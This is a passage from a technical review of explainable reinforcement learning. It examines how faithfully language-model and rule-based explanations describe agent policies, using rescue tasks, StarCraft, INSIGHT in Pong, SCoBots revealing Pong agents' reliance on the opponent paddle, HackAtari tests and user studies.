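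The most revealing states are ambiguous ones, where the agent's current move fits both rescuing and searching but its next move would not fit both. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the right strategy in these states and for the fixed agents. The last column shows how often GPT-4, using its own explanation, correctly predicted the fixed agents' next action. For each figure on the ambiguous states, a human expert graded 20 explanations.

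| Information given to GPT-4 about the agent | Rescue strategy identified | Search strategy identified | Fixed strategy identified | Fixed agent's next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Current state and samples of past behaviour | 60% | 0% | 5% | 65% |
| Current state only | 70% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Without the path, GPT-4 explained nearly everything as an attempt to rescue people. That explanation fits agents that rescue people as soon as they can, so testing only such agents would have made the explanations look much better than they were. The failures with the other agents suggest that GPT-4 was describing the goals a reasonable agent would have. Including the path corrected this in most cases, which I think is the method's main achievement.

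The explanations were less reliable about where an agent was going. When a search agent was in an ambiguous state, explanations based on the path gave the correct destination only 35% of the time. When a search agent was about to reach its destination, these explanations were correct 70% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4 given only the current state.

For the fixed agents, the input that led to better predictions led to worse explanations. Given samples of past behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the agents' next moves because it noticed that they moved north and south, but it never identified why they did so. Given the path, it usually recognized that the agent was following a set route, but it predicted only 40% of the next moves because the path contains little information about what comes next.

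### What the hallucination counts measure

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, such as saying there is rubble in an empty room. Zhang and colleagues first counted hallucinations in 30 explanations, separating factual errors from incorrect assumptions, and found significantly fewer with the path. In their larger test, in *Understanding Your Agent*, hallucination rates were between 0% and 15% with the path, depending on the agent and the type of state, and between 12% and 60% with the current state alone. Samples of past behaviour sometimes raised the rate. For the fixed agents, it was 57% with samples, 30% with the current state alone and 5% with the path.

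Part of this advantage may come from the format. In the rescue task, the prompt gives the path in English phrases such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", while the other two methods describe each room with a row of five ones and zeros that the language model has to decode. Zhang and colleagues chose the compact format because a full description in English would have been very long. In Pacman, the prompt gave the current state as labelled facts, such as whether there was food to the south. GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanations there, and judged the one from the current state most correct 40% of the time, compared with 32% for the one from the path. The Pacman tree was also less accurate, which may account for some of this difference. A fair test would use the same kind of English phrases in every prompt.

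Explanations with few hallucinations can still be unfaithful. For example, "The medic went east because there is a victim to the east" may be accurate about the victim even if the medic ignores victims. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between hallucinations and how well GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action.

### What people predicted and what they preferred

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict an agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. People did significantly better with explanations from the path than with any of the three alternatives: no explanation, explanations from samples of behaviour, or a template that listed the conditions on the path. The odds ratios were about 4, 14 and 18, but which ratio belongs to which comparison differs between the main text and the appendix. Even the smallest would raise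 a 50% chance of a correct prediction to 80%.

These explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's in how often they led to correct predictions. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the test depended on only 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't.

People didn't always prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent better. They found explanations from samples of behaviour about as helpful as those from the path, even though their predictions were much worse with the explanations from samples. In interviews, some participants recognized that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for some other agent. They also preferred the human expert's explanations to those from the path.

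These preferences differ from those in the earlier studies. In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 participants preferred the path over samples of behaviour and did not prefer the human explanations. Only the preference for the language model's explanations over the template was found in all three papers. This preference is unsurprising because the template repeats dozens of conditions about rooms the engineer is not in.

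Hallucinations generally made little difference to these preferences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, because the errors participants reported were not significantly related to the real ones. But the odds ratio of 1.62 is a very imprecise estimate. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, so the data are also consistent with people being quite good at noticing errors.

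The method lets people ask follow-up questions. In *Understanding Your Agent*, ten participants found this helpful mainly when the agent explored before rescuing anyone, which they hadn't expected. But the answers can go beyond the evidence. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 answers that the victim may have been missing from the observation, or that the medic may have failed to consider it, possibly because of a flaw in its algorithm. GPT-4 bases this only on the lack of any reference to the victim in the path, and a short path can leave out something the agent responds to. For "what if" questions, putting the victim in the room and running the agent again would give a much better answer.

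### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hide the action being explained from the language model that writes the explanation, because a model that knows the action can find a reason for almost any choice. In their StarCraft task, where small teams of units fight each other, the model receives only the preceding states, actions and rewards. It must write reasoning that lets a reader infer what the agent did next.

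During training, three other language models each receive the context and the explanation, and score how likely each possible action is to follow. A high score for the action the agent took means that the explanation indicated the right action.

Yang and colleagues don't use these scores as rewards directly. They first train a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random numbers into realistic scores. If z₀ is a list of random numbers, one for each possible action, and z₁ is a reader's list of scores, the points on a straight line between them are

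z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀,

where t runs from 0 to 1. At each point, a network φ has to predict the direction from z₀ to z₁, and training minimizes the squared error

‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t, context, explanation)‖².

With two possible actions, z₀ might be (0.2, 0.4) and z₁ (0.9, 0.1), so the correct direction is (0.7, −0.3). After training, the model starts from new random numbers and follows the predicted directions until t reaches 1. Different starting numbers can give different scores, which stand for the opinions different readers might have. The reward is based on the average score for the agent's real action.

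The reward for each sentence of an explanation is the change it makes to this score. Suppose the score for "retreat" is 0.30 before the explanation, then 0.50, 0.45 and 0.90 after its three sentences. The rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.45, which add up to the total increase of 0.60. The explanation model also gets a reward of 1 at the end if the predicted action is correct. Reinforcement learning then trains the explanation model on these rewards.

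Yang and colleagues argue that the flow model also removes some of the noise in the readers' scores, and so comes closer to human judgement. They state the bound

distance from human judgement ≤ ε + L · √n · |σ − σᵣ|,

where ε is how far the flow model is from the readers' scores, L is how much it can stretch distances, n is the number of possible actions, σ is the spread of the random starting numbers and σᵣ is the spread of the readers' noise. If σ equals σᵣ, the flow model should be within ε of human judgement. But it is also within ε of the readers' scores, so those scores can be at most 2ε from human judgement. The paper gives that distance as √n · σᵣ, which is 2 for four actions and a noise level of 1. As printed, the bound therefore can't hold in this case unless ε is at least 1, which would be a poor fit. The assumption that readers' errors are random noise is doubtful as well, since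 GPT-4's habit of seeing every agent as a rescuer was a consistent bias.

The case for the method therefore rests on its results. GPT-4o inferred the StarCraft agents' actions correctly from 76.4% of the explanations. The figure was 64.0% when Yang and colleagues used the readers' scores directly as rewards, and 72.2% for the best competing training method. An explanation could succeed by simply naming the action, but accuracy fell only to 74.3% when they masked any action it named. On 59 simulated household tasks, their method's success rate for whole tasks was 70.2%, compared with 67.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

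They also tested the explanations with 45 people, who inferred the answer correctly 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for explanations from the next best method. But these explanations were for multiple-choice maths problems, where a good explanation is a worked solution. It is much harder to say what a person would learn from an explanation of a StarCraft agent.

### Does rewarding predictive text reward causal text?

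Hiding the action from the explanation model is an improvement on rationales written after seeing the action. The model loses reward when it guesses wrong, so it has to learn something about what this particular policy tends to do. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the weakest of the three requirements, prediction, is met.

However, the reward doesn't distinguish between reasons that predict the same action. For the GetOut agent that follows a lamp, "the key is on the right" and "the lamp is on the right" both lead a reader to expect the agent to go right. The sentence about the key may even get a higher reward, because readers expect agents to go for keys, so training could favour the false reason.

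The initial training encourages this too. Before the reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues train the explanation model on text by o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which was given the actions and wrote reasons for them. People rated these explanations highly for how well they revealed the actions, but o1-mini had no access to the computation behind them. The finished explanation model works rather like a second policy that reasons in words towards the same action as the first.

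One could make the reward stricter by moving the key, running the policy again and rewarding explanations that let a reader predict both the original action and the new one. The sentence about the key would then lose reward whenever the agent kept following the lamp, which would favour reasons that the action depends on.

### Templates compared with language models

*Templated vs. Generative*, a 2024 user study by Gregory LeMasurier, Christian Tagliamonte and colleagues, compared templated explanations of robot failures with explanations generated by a language model. Love and colleagues report that users found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy. The study followed up on a system that gives a language model the robot's behaviour tree, its current state and any assumptions that have failed.

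The templates had to express different content, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the preference for the language model in the rescue task. A robot's failure may have one known cause, which a template can state in a short sentence, while the rescue template had to describe a whole path. Templates probably work well when something else has already selected the reason. Trust and ease of understanding are measures of plausibility, so neither result shows which explanations were more faithful.

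Love and colleagues tested correctness in simulations of the memory exercise. They changed one attribute of a simulated user, such as setting memory to 0, and found the first point where the robot behaved differently. They then asked why and checked whether the answer included the changed attribute. Their search found it in all 196 cases where the behaviour differed. Two language models given the same information, including the complete tree and a log of events, found it in 6% to 53% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. When asked for a single reason, the smaller model also mentioned nonexistent variables in almost every run.

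The comparison favours the search because it tries every single change, so it was almost certain to include the right one, and it returned about ten explanations on average. With one of the two prompts, the language models could give only one reason, and a different but correct reason didn't count. Love and colleagues therefore also measured how often the language models' reasons were among those the search had found, which was 59% at best. Both models were small, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and much stronger ones exist. Still, a readable policy and a complete record of what happened were not enough to make these models' explanations correct.

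Love and colleagues suggest using the search to find the reasons and a language model to summarize them or put them into ordinary English. The language model could still distort a reason when rewording it, but anyone could compare its sentence with the original reason.

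## What happens when a language model explains a symbolic policy?

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published both a policy's reason for one decision in the Atari game Pong and a language model's explanation of it, so readers can check whether the explanation distorts the reason. Their system, INSIGHT, learns policies that are equations over object coordinates, not first-order rules. The equations refer to particular things, such as the ball's distance from the top of the screen, and contain no predicates such as closeby or variables that can stand for any object.

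### Learning coordinates and equations

INSIGHT starts from images, so it first has to find the objects in them. A neural agent plays the game while the system records about 10,000 frames. One existing vision model outlines the objects in these frames and another tracks them. Outlining alone takes about 70 milliseconds per image, so Luo and colleagues train a small network to predict which objects are present, how big they are and where. The finished agent needs about 2 milliseconds per decision. Object coordinates run from 0 to 1, with vertical positions measured down from the top. The agent uses the latest four frames to detect movement.

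Two actors then learn at the same time. The neural actor plays the game and learns from reward with PPO. Its inputs are the perception network's hidden features, which can carry more information than coordinates. The second actor computes a score for each action from the coordinates alone, using addition, multiplication, squares, cubes and constants. A penalty on its weights keeps the equations short. This actor learns by imitation, minimizing the average over the visited states of

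−Σ π_neural(a|s) · ln π_equations(a|s),

where the sum runs over the actions. Like GRAIL's alignment loss, it is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Luo and colleagues used a neural actor alongside short equations over coordinates because the equations can't represent every policy an agent might need to try while exploring. When they removed the neural actor and trained the equations directly on reward, the agent did worse in three of five games.

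GPT-4's explanations describe the equations. The equations are the trained agent's policy because the agent draws its actions from the probabilities they produce, even though they began as an imitation of another policy. The explanations don't describe the neural actor, which may prefer different actions in some states and for different reasons.

The perception network also remains opaque, and its coordinates can be wrong. Training on reward usually made them more accurate for the objects the equations use. In Pong, the average error was 1.3% of the screen, compared with 3.1% for a version with fixed perception. But in Breakout the error was higher than with fixed perception, at 5.4% compared with 2.5%. In Freeway it was still about 15%, so an equation that mentions a car's position may be using a location some distance from the car.

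The equations cost the agent little or nothing in score. The table gives average returns over three training runs.

| Game | INSIGHT | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | −7.2 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | – |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 2.4 |
| Qbert | 16,979 | 17,879 | – |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 80 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 0 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 3.4 |
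| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | – |

Most of INSIGHT's leads over the neural agent are too uncertain to show that it performs better. In Enduro, for instance, the neural agent's standard deviation was 730, larger than its average score. The comparison is unfair to NUDGE for most games, because Luo and colleagues adapted a rule template written for Asterix instead of designing rules for each game.

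### What GPT-4 receives

The prompt describes the goal of Pong, the three actions (up, down and no operation) and the coordinate system, and then lists the equations. Luo and colleagues call this step concept grounding, which here means telling GPT-4 which object each variable belongs to. For example, y_ball,4 is the ball's vertical coordinate in the latest frame.

In the published Pong policy, the score for "up" is

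−1.1·t₁ + 0.15 − 0.21·t₃ − 0.041·t₄,

where t₁ is the square of a weighted sum of coordinates, and t₃ and t₄ are cubes of two other weighted sums. When GPT-4 had to interpret such equations in one go, it replied vaguely that the policy was complex and non-linear. The final prompts therefore ask it to work out how the coordinates affect the intermediate quantities, then how these affect the scores, and only then to summarize.

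To explain a single decision, GPT-4 also receives the action, the coordinates' values and the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to each coordinate. The instructions require an explanation based entirely on the equations, values and gradients, but they also suggest considering whether the action would earn the agent a point. GPT-4 can't determine that from those inputs alone, so it has to use its knowledge of Pong.

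### Checking the Pong explanation

In the published example, the agent moves its paddle up, and GPT-4 makes several observations that follow from the numbers. It correctly says that the ball is rising, since the ball's vertical coordinate goes from 0.831 to 0.799, 0.749 and 0.699 over the four frames. It writes that the ball is "not the most dominant factor" because the gradients for the ball's height are tiny, around 10⁻¹⁰. It reports gradients of around 10⁻⁸ for the opponent's paddle and concludes that the opponent matters more. It also counts the current position of the agent's own paddle as a significant influence.

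The conclusion then gives three reasons for moving up.

| Reason in the conclusion | What the inputs show |
|---|---|
| The ball is rising. | It is, but its gradients are much smaller than the opponent's. |
| The opponent's paddle is also rising, possibly to hit the ball. | The opponent's gradients are positive, so a higher opponent makes "up" less likely. |
| The agent's paddle is below the ball's path and has to rise to hit it. | A lower paddle does make "up" more likely, but the equations contain no aim of hitting the ball. |

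GPT-4 didn't say that the list was in order of importance, but a reader could easily assume so, and all three reasons mention the ball. The mistake about the opponent is more serious. Vertical coordinates increase downwards, so a positive gradient means that "up" becomes more likely as the opponent moves down. GPT-4 correctly identified the opponent as influential, but gave the opponent's upward movement as a reason for the action when it was a reason against it.

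A short explanation can therefore describe the policy faithfully and then summarize it unfaithfully. Someone who read only the conclusion would get an ordinary account of how people play Pong and miss the more useful finding that the agent seems to be exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing. Luo and colleagues take this finding from the detailed part of the explanation. (Shindo and colleagues mention that neural Pong agents tend to do this too.) The part shown of another sample explanation in the paper doesn't mention the opponent and calls a move "primarily influenced" by the need to match the ball's height.

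Luo and colleagues also point out an error in the detailed part. GPT-4 wrote that the agent's paddle had been moving down overall, which was wrong, possibly because the predicted coordinates fluctuated. If so, GPT-4 accurately described the equations' inputs, and the error came from the perception network. Such errors can be large. In an example printed with the prompt, the paddle's coordinate is 1.0 for three frames and then 0.0, as if the paddle had jumped from the bottom of the screen to the top in one step.

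They also doubt a general pattern that GPT-4 found in the equations, that "up" is less likely when the agent's paddle is already high or moving upwards. They write that this is right for t₃, but that it is hard to determine how t₁ changes. However, the direction of that change can be worked out from the printed equation. All the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so with the printed coefficients the sum inside t₁ is always negative. Raising the paddle brings this sum closer to zero, which reduces t₁ and increases the score for "up". That works against GPT-4's pattern, but the latest paddle position has a coefficient of 0.39 in t₃ and only 0.018 in t₁, so the effect through t₃ is much larger in ordinary positions. GPT-4 was therefore probably right about a high paddle, though it may not have checked both terms.

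### What such small gradients can prove

Gradients of 10⁻⁸ might suggest that the opponent hardly matters either. But gradients also become tiny when the agent is almost certain of its action. The gradient of ln p(up) with respect to a coordinate is

Σ p(k) · (slope of the score for up − slope of the score for k),

where k runs over the other actions. If "up" has nearly all the probability, every p(k) is close to zero, and so is the whole sum. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes this problem for image classifiers. One network recognized an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and a heatmap based on the gradients of that probability failed to highlight the animal.

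Suppose there are only two actions and a coordinate changes the difference between their scores at a rate of 20. If "up" has a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 10. If its probability is 1 − 10⁻⁹, the gradient is 0.00000002, even though the coordinate affects the scores from the equations just as strongly. INSIGHT often makes the policy nearly certain because it multiplies all the scores by 10 before the softmax. A lead of 2 becomes 20, and the other action's probability falls to about two in a billion.

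The gradients are therefore small mainly because the agent was almost certain to go up. Their relative sizes are still informative, because with one main alternative action, the same small p(k) multiplies every coordinate's gradient. The gradients for the opponent's paddle are at least about 13 times as large as those for the ball. The example printed with the prompt uses a different Pong policy. Its gradients are millions of times larger but rank in mostly the same order, reaching 0.049 for the agent's paddle, 0.021 for the opponent's and 0.0013 for the ball.

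That example also shows that considering one coordinate at a time can miss the policy's response to movement. The gradient for the agent's paddle is 0.046 in the third frame and −0.049 in the fourth, so moving the paddle by the same amount in both frames would change almost nothing, while an upward movement between them would make "up" more likely.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, but the equations can also show what would have happened in the published decision if the ball had been somewhere else entirely. Together with the ball's gradients, they imply that the score for "up" was at least about 20 higher than the score for any other action after the multiplication by 10. With the printed coefficients, moving the ball from the top of the screen to the bottom in all four frames would change this lead by at most about 11, so the agent would still have gone up with a probability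 of more than 99%. The coefficients are rounded, but the margin is wide enough that the ball's height almost certainly made no difference to this decision if everything else stayed the same.

The opponent's position can change which move the equations favor. Suppose both paddles are at their usual horizontal positions, the agent's paddle has a vertical coordinate of 0.8 and the ball is where it was in the example. The equations then favor "down" if the opponent is at the top of the screen and "up" if it is at the bottom. In an ordinary game the opponent follows the ball, so "the agent follows the ball" may still predict many moves correctly, much as "it goes to the key" did for the agent that was following a lamp.

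### Have later studies measured the loss?

Luo and colleagues left quantitative evaluation of INSIGHT's explanations to future work, and no later paper appears to have done it. However, several studies have evaluated similar translations quantitatively.

*Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) is the closest test of such explanations. GPT-4 described short programs that play a strategy game, without using programming jargon, and a second copy of GPT-4 tried to rebuild each program from its description. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94% of the time. A different program picked at random from the same collection matched 73% of the time, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the description. When many useless lines were added to the programs without changing their behaviour, agreement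 fell to 73%, no better than the random choice. These figures use the best of five attempts at rebuilding, so they are somewhat high. They suggest that a language model can describe a short, uncluttered policy well, and that clutter alone can ruin the description. INSIGHT's equations, in which t₁ alone has more than twenty terms, look more like the cluttered programs.

Other studies concern ordinary predictions, such as whether a student will pass. They use SHAP, a method that scores how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction, and have a language model turn the scores into a story. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, found that four models nearly always described the direction of a feature's effect correctly. They then reversed all the directions without telling the models, so that the scores implied, for example, that scoring goals hurt a football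 team's chances of winning an award. The stories still gave the original, sensible direction in 15% to 31% of cases, whereas a model that followed its input would almost never have done so. The models had apparently replaced some of the implausible directions with plausible ones. GPT-4 may have done the same in Pong, where it is odd for a player to pay more attention to the opponent than to the ball.

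Better models reduce such errors. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found that certain feature values led language models to make plausible but false statements, so some social groups received less faithful explanations than others. These differences disappeared with a more faithful model.

Automatic checking also helps. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), He and Martens started with 100 stories by an older DeepSeek model, the worst of four batches, and found errors in about 30. Their system uses a language model to extract each feature's stated rank, direction and value, compares these with the SHAP scores using ordinary code, and sends any errors back for revision. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, two revisions cut the faulty stories to 3. When they added a step to make the text flow better, the ranks became less accurate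 on four of the five datasets. A similar check on the Pong explanation would probably have caught the wrong direction for the opponent. It would not establish that the gradients were a good account of the decision, because it assumes the scores are correct.

A faithful written explanation may also add little to the numbers it describes. In an experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models predicted how an output would change. They were right 57.9% of the time with both a written explanation and the SHAP scores, and 53.3% of the time with the scores alone, a difference that was not significant. People who can't read SHAP scores might benefit more from the written explanation.

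Another solution is to generate the explanation without a language model. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to interpret the user's question, such as when the agent will take a given action. Their software then summarizes the recorded states and puts the result into a fixed template. They tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest. Because the wording is fixed, the software can turn each explanation back into rules and compare the actions they choose with the agent's recorded actions. With the most detailed settings, these matched about 80% of the time.

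## What have explanations revealed that scores did not?

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Someone who saw only an average score of 17 would naturally assume that the agent had learned to follow the ball.

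### A policy built from objects and relations

The readable agents are called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A concept bottleneck is a stage of a model that passes on only quantities a person can name. SCoBots have two. The first turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties. The second applies functions that people have chosen, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The agent uses the resulting numbers to choose its action.

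For this last step, Delfosse and colleagues train a small neural network on the game's rewards and then use VIPER to turn it into a decision tree. The tree replaces the network as the agent's policy, so it is not just a surrogate. Its tests are easy to read, though they refer to particular objects rather than to the variables used in first-order rules. In Skiing, one agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The ready-made relations matter because a tree that tests one number at a time can't subtract one position from another. Without them, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while neural networks that chose actions from the same lists of objects did clearly worse in only one.

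In Pong, the published path through the tree depends on the vertical distance between the two paddles and makes little use of the ball's position. This puzzled the researchers until they looked at how the opponent moves. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. An agent that keeps level with the opponent is therefore almost always level with the ball too.

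This is the same problem as the lamp and the key, in a game that researchers have used for over a decade. The scores did not reveal it, since the agents averaged 17.2, compared with 14.6 for the human reference, and watching the agents play would not have helped much either.

### Changing what the opponent does

To check their reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues ran the trained agents in a version of Pong where the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. The SCoBots dropped to the level of random play, which scores −20.7. So did ordinary neural agents that learned from pixels, which had averaged 16.4 in normal Pong.

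In the other version, called LazyEnemy, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that copies the opponent's height will wait where the ball came from, not where it is going. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on neural agents from six training methods:

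| Training method | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The PPO agent won by about 21 to 3 against the original opponent but lost by about 6 to 21 against the lazy one. People who tried both versions did better against the lazy opponent, so the change had not made the game harder. The IMPALA agent scored about the same in both versions, with overlapping confidence intervals. It apparently has some other way of finding the ball, so not all Pong agents follow the opponent, though many do.

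The tree shows that a SCoBot compares the paddles in the state shown, because the tree chooses the action. But one path doesn't show how often the agent uses other branches, or whether it could still return the ball if the opponent's position stopped being useful. The pixel-based agents are separate policies that nobody can read, so the tree is at most a reason to suspect that they depend on the opponent. The evidence that they do comes from changing the opponent and seeing them fail.

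The invisible opponent is the weaker of the two tests, since a network that has never seen the screen without a second paddle might fail simply because the picture is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy keeps every object on the screen and changes only the opponent's position. This still puts the agent in situations it never met in training, as any test must when it separates two things that always occurred together. A collapse in performance therefore shows that the agent's play depends on where the opponent is, but not that it ignores the ball or computes the distance between the paddles. For the SCoBots, the tree supplies that detail. It also gave the researchers a reason to try freezing the opponent, which would otherwise have been an odd experiment.

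### Taking the opponent away

Because the policy works with named objects, Delfosse and colleagues could correct it simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training SCoBots without it. These agents averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

The second result was certain in advance, since hiding an object can't affect an agent that never receives information about it. The first is more informative because it shows that a SCoBot can play Pong well seeing only the ball and its own paddle. Seeing the opponent is therefore unnecessary, and the original agents failed without it for some other reason. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

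The reason training favours the opponent is less clear. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle is a more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen. That may well be right for agents that take pixels as input, but the SCoBots got object positions from the game's memory through OCAtari, where flicker may make no difference.

The same paper describes a second fault, in which agents playing Kangaroo fight monkeys for points instead of climbing to the child. SCoBots without human guidance averaged 2,777 points, close to the human 3,035, but did not complete the level. With an added reward for getting closer to the child, they completed it and averaged 4,050. The fault was not apparent from the score either, but anyone who watched the agent would have noticed it. Pong is a better case for explanations because both the score and the behaviour looked right.

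### How common are such shortcuts?

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues make the variations by overwriting values in a game's memory while it runs. In LazyEnemy, the software keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value while the ball is moving towards the agent.

Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. If an agent does worse in an easier game, this suggests that it learned something other than the intended skill, whereas a drop in a harder game may be due to the difficulty alone. To check whether the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games, all except Bank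 Heist and Ms. Pacman.

The neural agents mostly did worse, often dramatically. These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | The paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All the blocks are red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Freeway | The cars are stationary | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
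| Freeway | The cars are stationary at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

These drops probably don't all have the same cause. In Boxing, the networks may recognize their own boxer by its colour. In Kangaroo, an agent that learned to score by punching monkeys has none left to punch, so its low score reflects the goal it learned more than confusion about what is on the screen. The strangest results are in Freeway, where the PPO agent collapses with one arrangement of stationary cars while IMPALA does fine, and the reverse happens with the other arrangement. A bad score on an altered game shows that something in the change mattered to the agent, but identifying what mattered takes a more specific hypothesis, like the one the SCoBot's tree provided for Pong.

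We also can't use the 15 games to estimate how often shortcuts occur, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well. That choice is sensible for showing that the problem exists in many games, but it guarantees a high failure rate.

A newer benchmark makes such tests much easier to run. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 Atari games as code that researchers can edit directly, so they can move Kangaroo's ladders or change what earns a reward. They measure an agent's performance change as

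((S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)) / |S_org − R_org|,

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels stand for the modified and original games. If random play scores −20.7 in both versions of Pong, the PPO agent that fell from 18 to −15 has a change of (5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7, or −0.85. It lost 85% of its advantage over random play. Across 15 games, PPO agents lost performance on most modifications, including simplifications. Delfosse and colleagues warn, however, that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, so a drop is not always a sign of a shortcut.

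Another study from October 2026, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* by Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, found a much smaller problem for agents that learn from pixels. On HackAtari variations of ten games, a pixel-based PPO agent lost only 7% of its performance. Two kinds of agent that received lists of objects with their screen positions lost 30% and 62%, but only 4% and 7% when the positions were relative to an important object, usually the player. The choice of games and variations probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. The pixel-based agent was still not robust in general, since shifting the whole picture slightly reduced its performance by 88%.

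A list of objects makes shortcuts easier to find but doesn't prevent them. Relative positions would not have prevented the shortcut in Pong either, because the distance between the paddles is itself a relative position. Blüml and colleagues also found that object-based agents coped well with new colours but often failed when the gameplay changed. The tree-based SCoBots did comparatively well, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

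### Can people work out an agent's goal?

The people who discovered the Pong shortcut had built the agent and knew the game's program. Researchers seldom test whether other people can learn something similar from an explanation. According to one survey, only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the maze game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. The 100 participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to say which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which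 gives 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What participants saw | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Optimal Action Description | A sentence describing the next action | 28.7% |
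| SARFA | A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influence the next action | 22.5% |

Participants did better than chance on all four goals only with the video. The reward summary beat chance overall because of one agent, whose goal was to lose a life and which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance.

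Participants were often confident in wrong answers. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only about 24% of those were right. With the sentence about the next action, only 20.8% of the 48 answers they were most sure of were right. They rated that sentence almost as helpful as the video for understanding the agent's goal (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), although it led to far fewer correct answers. People's ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor measure of whether it helped them.

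Two of the four methods used English text, but neither gave a reason for the action. One described expected rewards and the other described only the action. None of the methods used logical rules, so the study doesn't show how people would do with NUDGE's rules, a SCoBot's tree or a rationale from a language model. Its best method shows the agent's behaviour, which helps when different goals lead to different behaviour. In normal Pong, however, a viewer could not tell from a video whether the agent follows the paddle or the ball.

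### Selected successes and misleading maps

The Pong case may be a success story picked from many attempts. Researchers have little reason to publish a policy that they read carefully and found nothing wrong with, or a suspicious condition that turned out to be harmless. Delfosse and colleagues studied nine games and report one shortcut that neither the score nor the agent's visible behaviour revealed. Other findings, such as those about the warehouse robots and INSIGHT's agent, are more modest or less certain. The Pong case shows that a readable policy can expose a hidden fault, but not how often this will happen or how many false alarms to expect.

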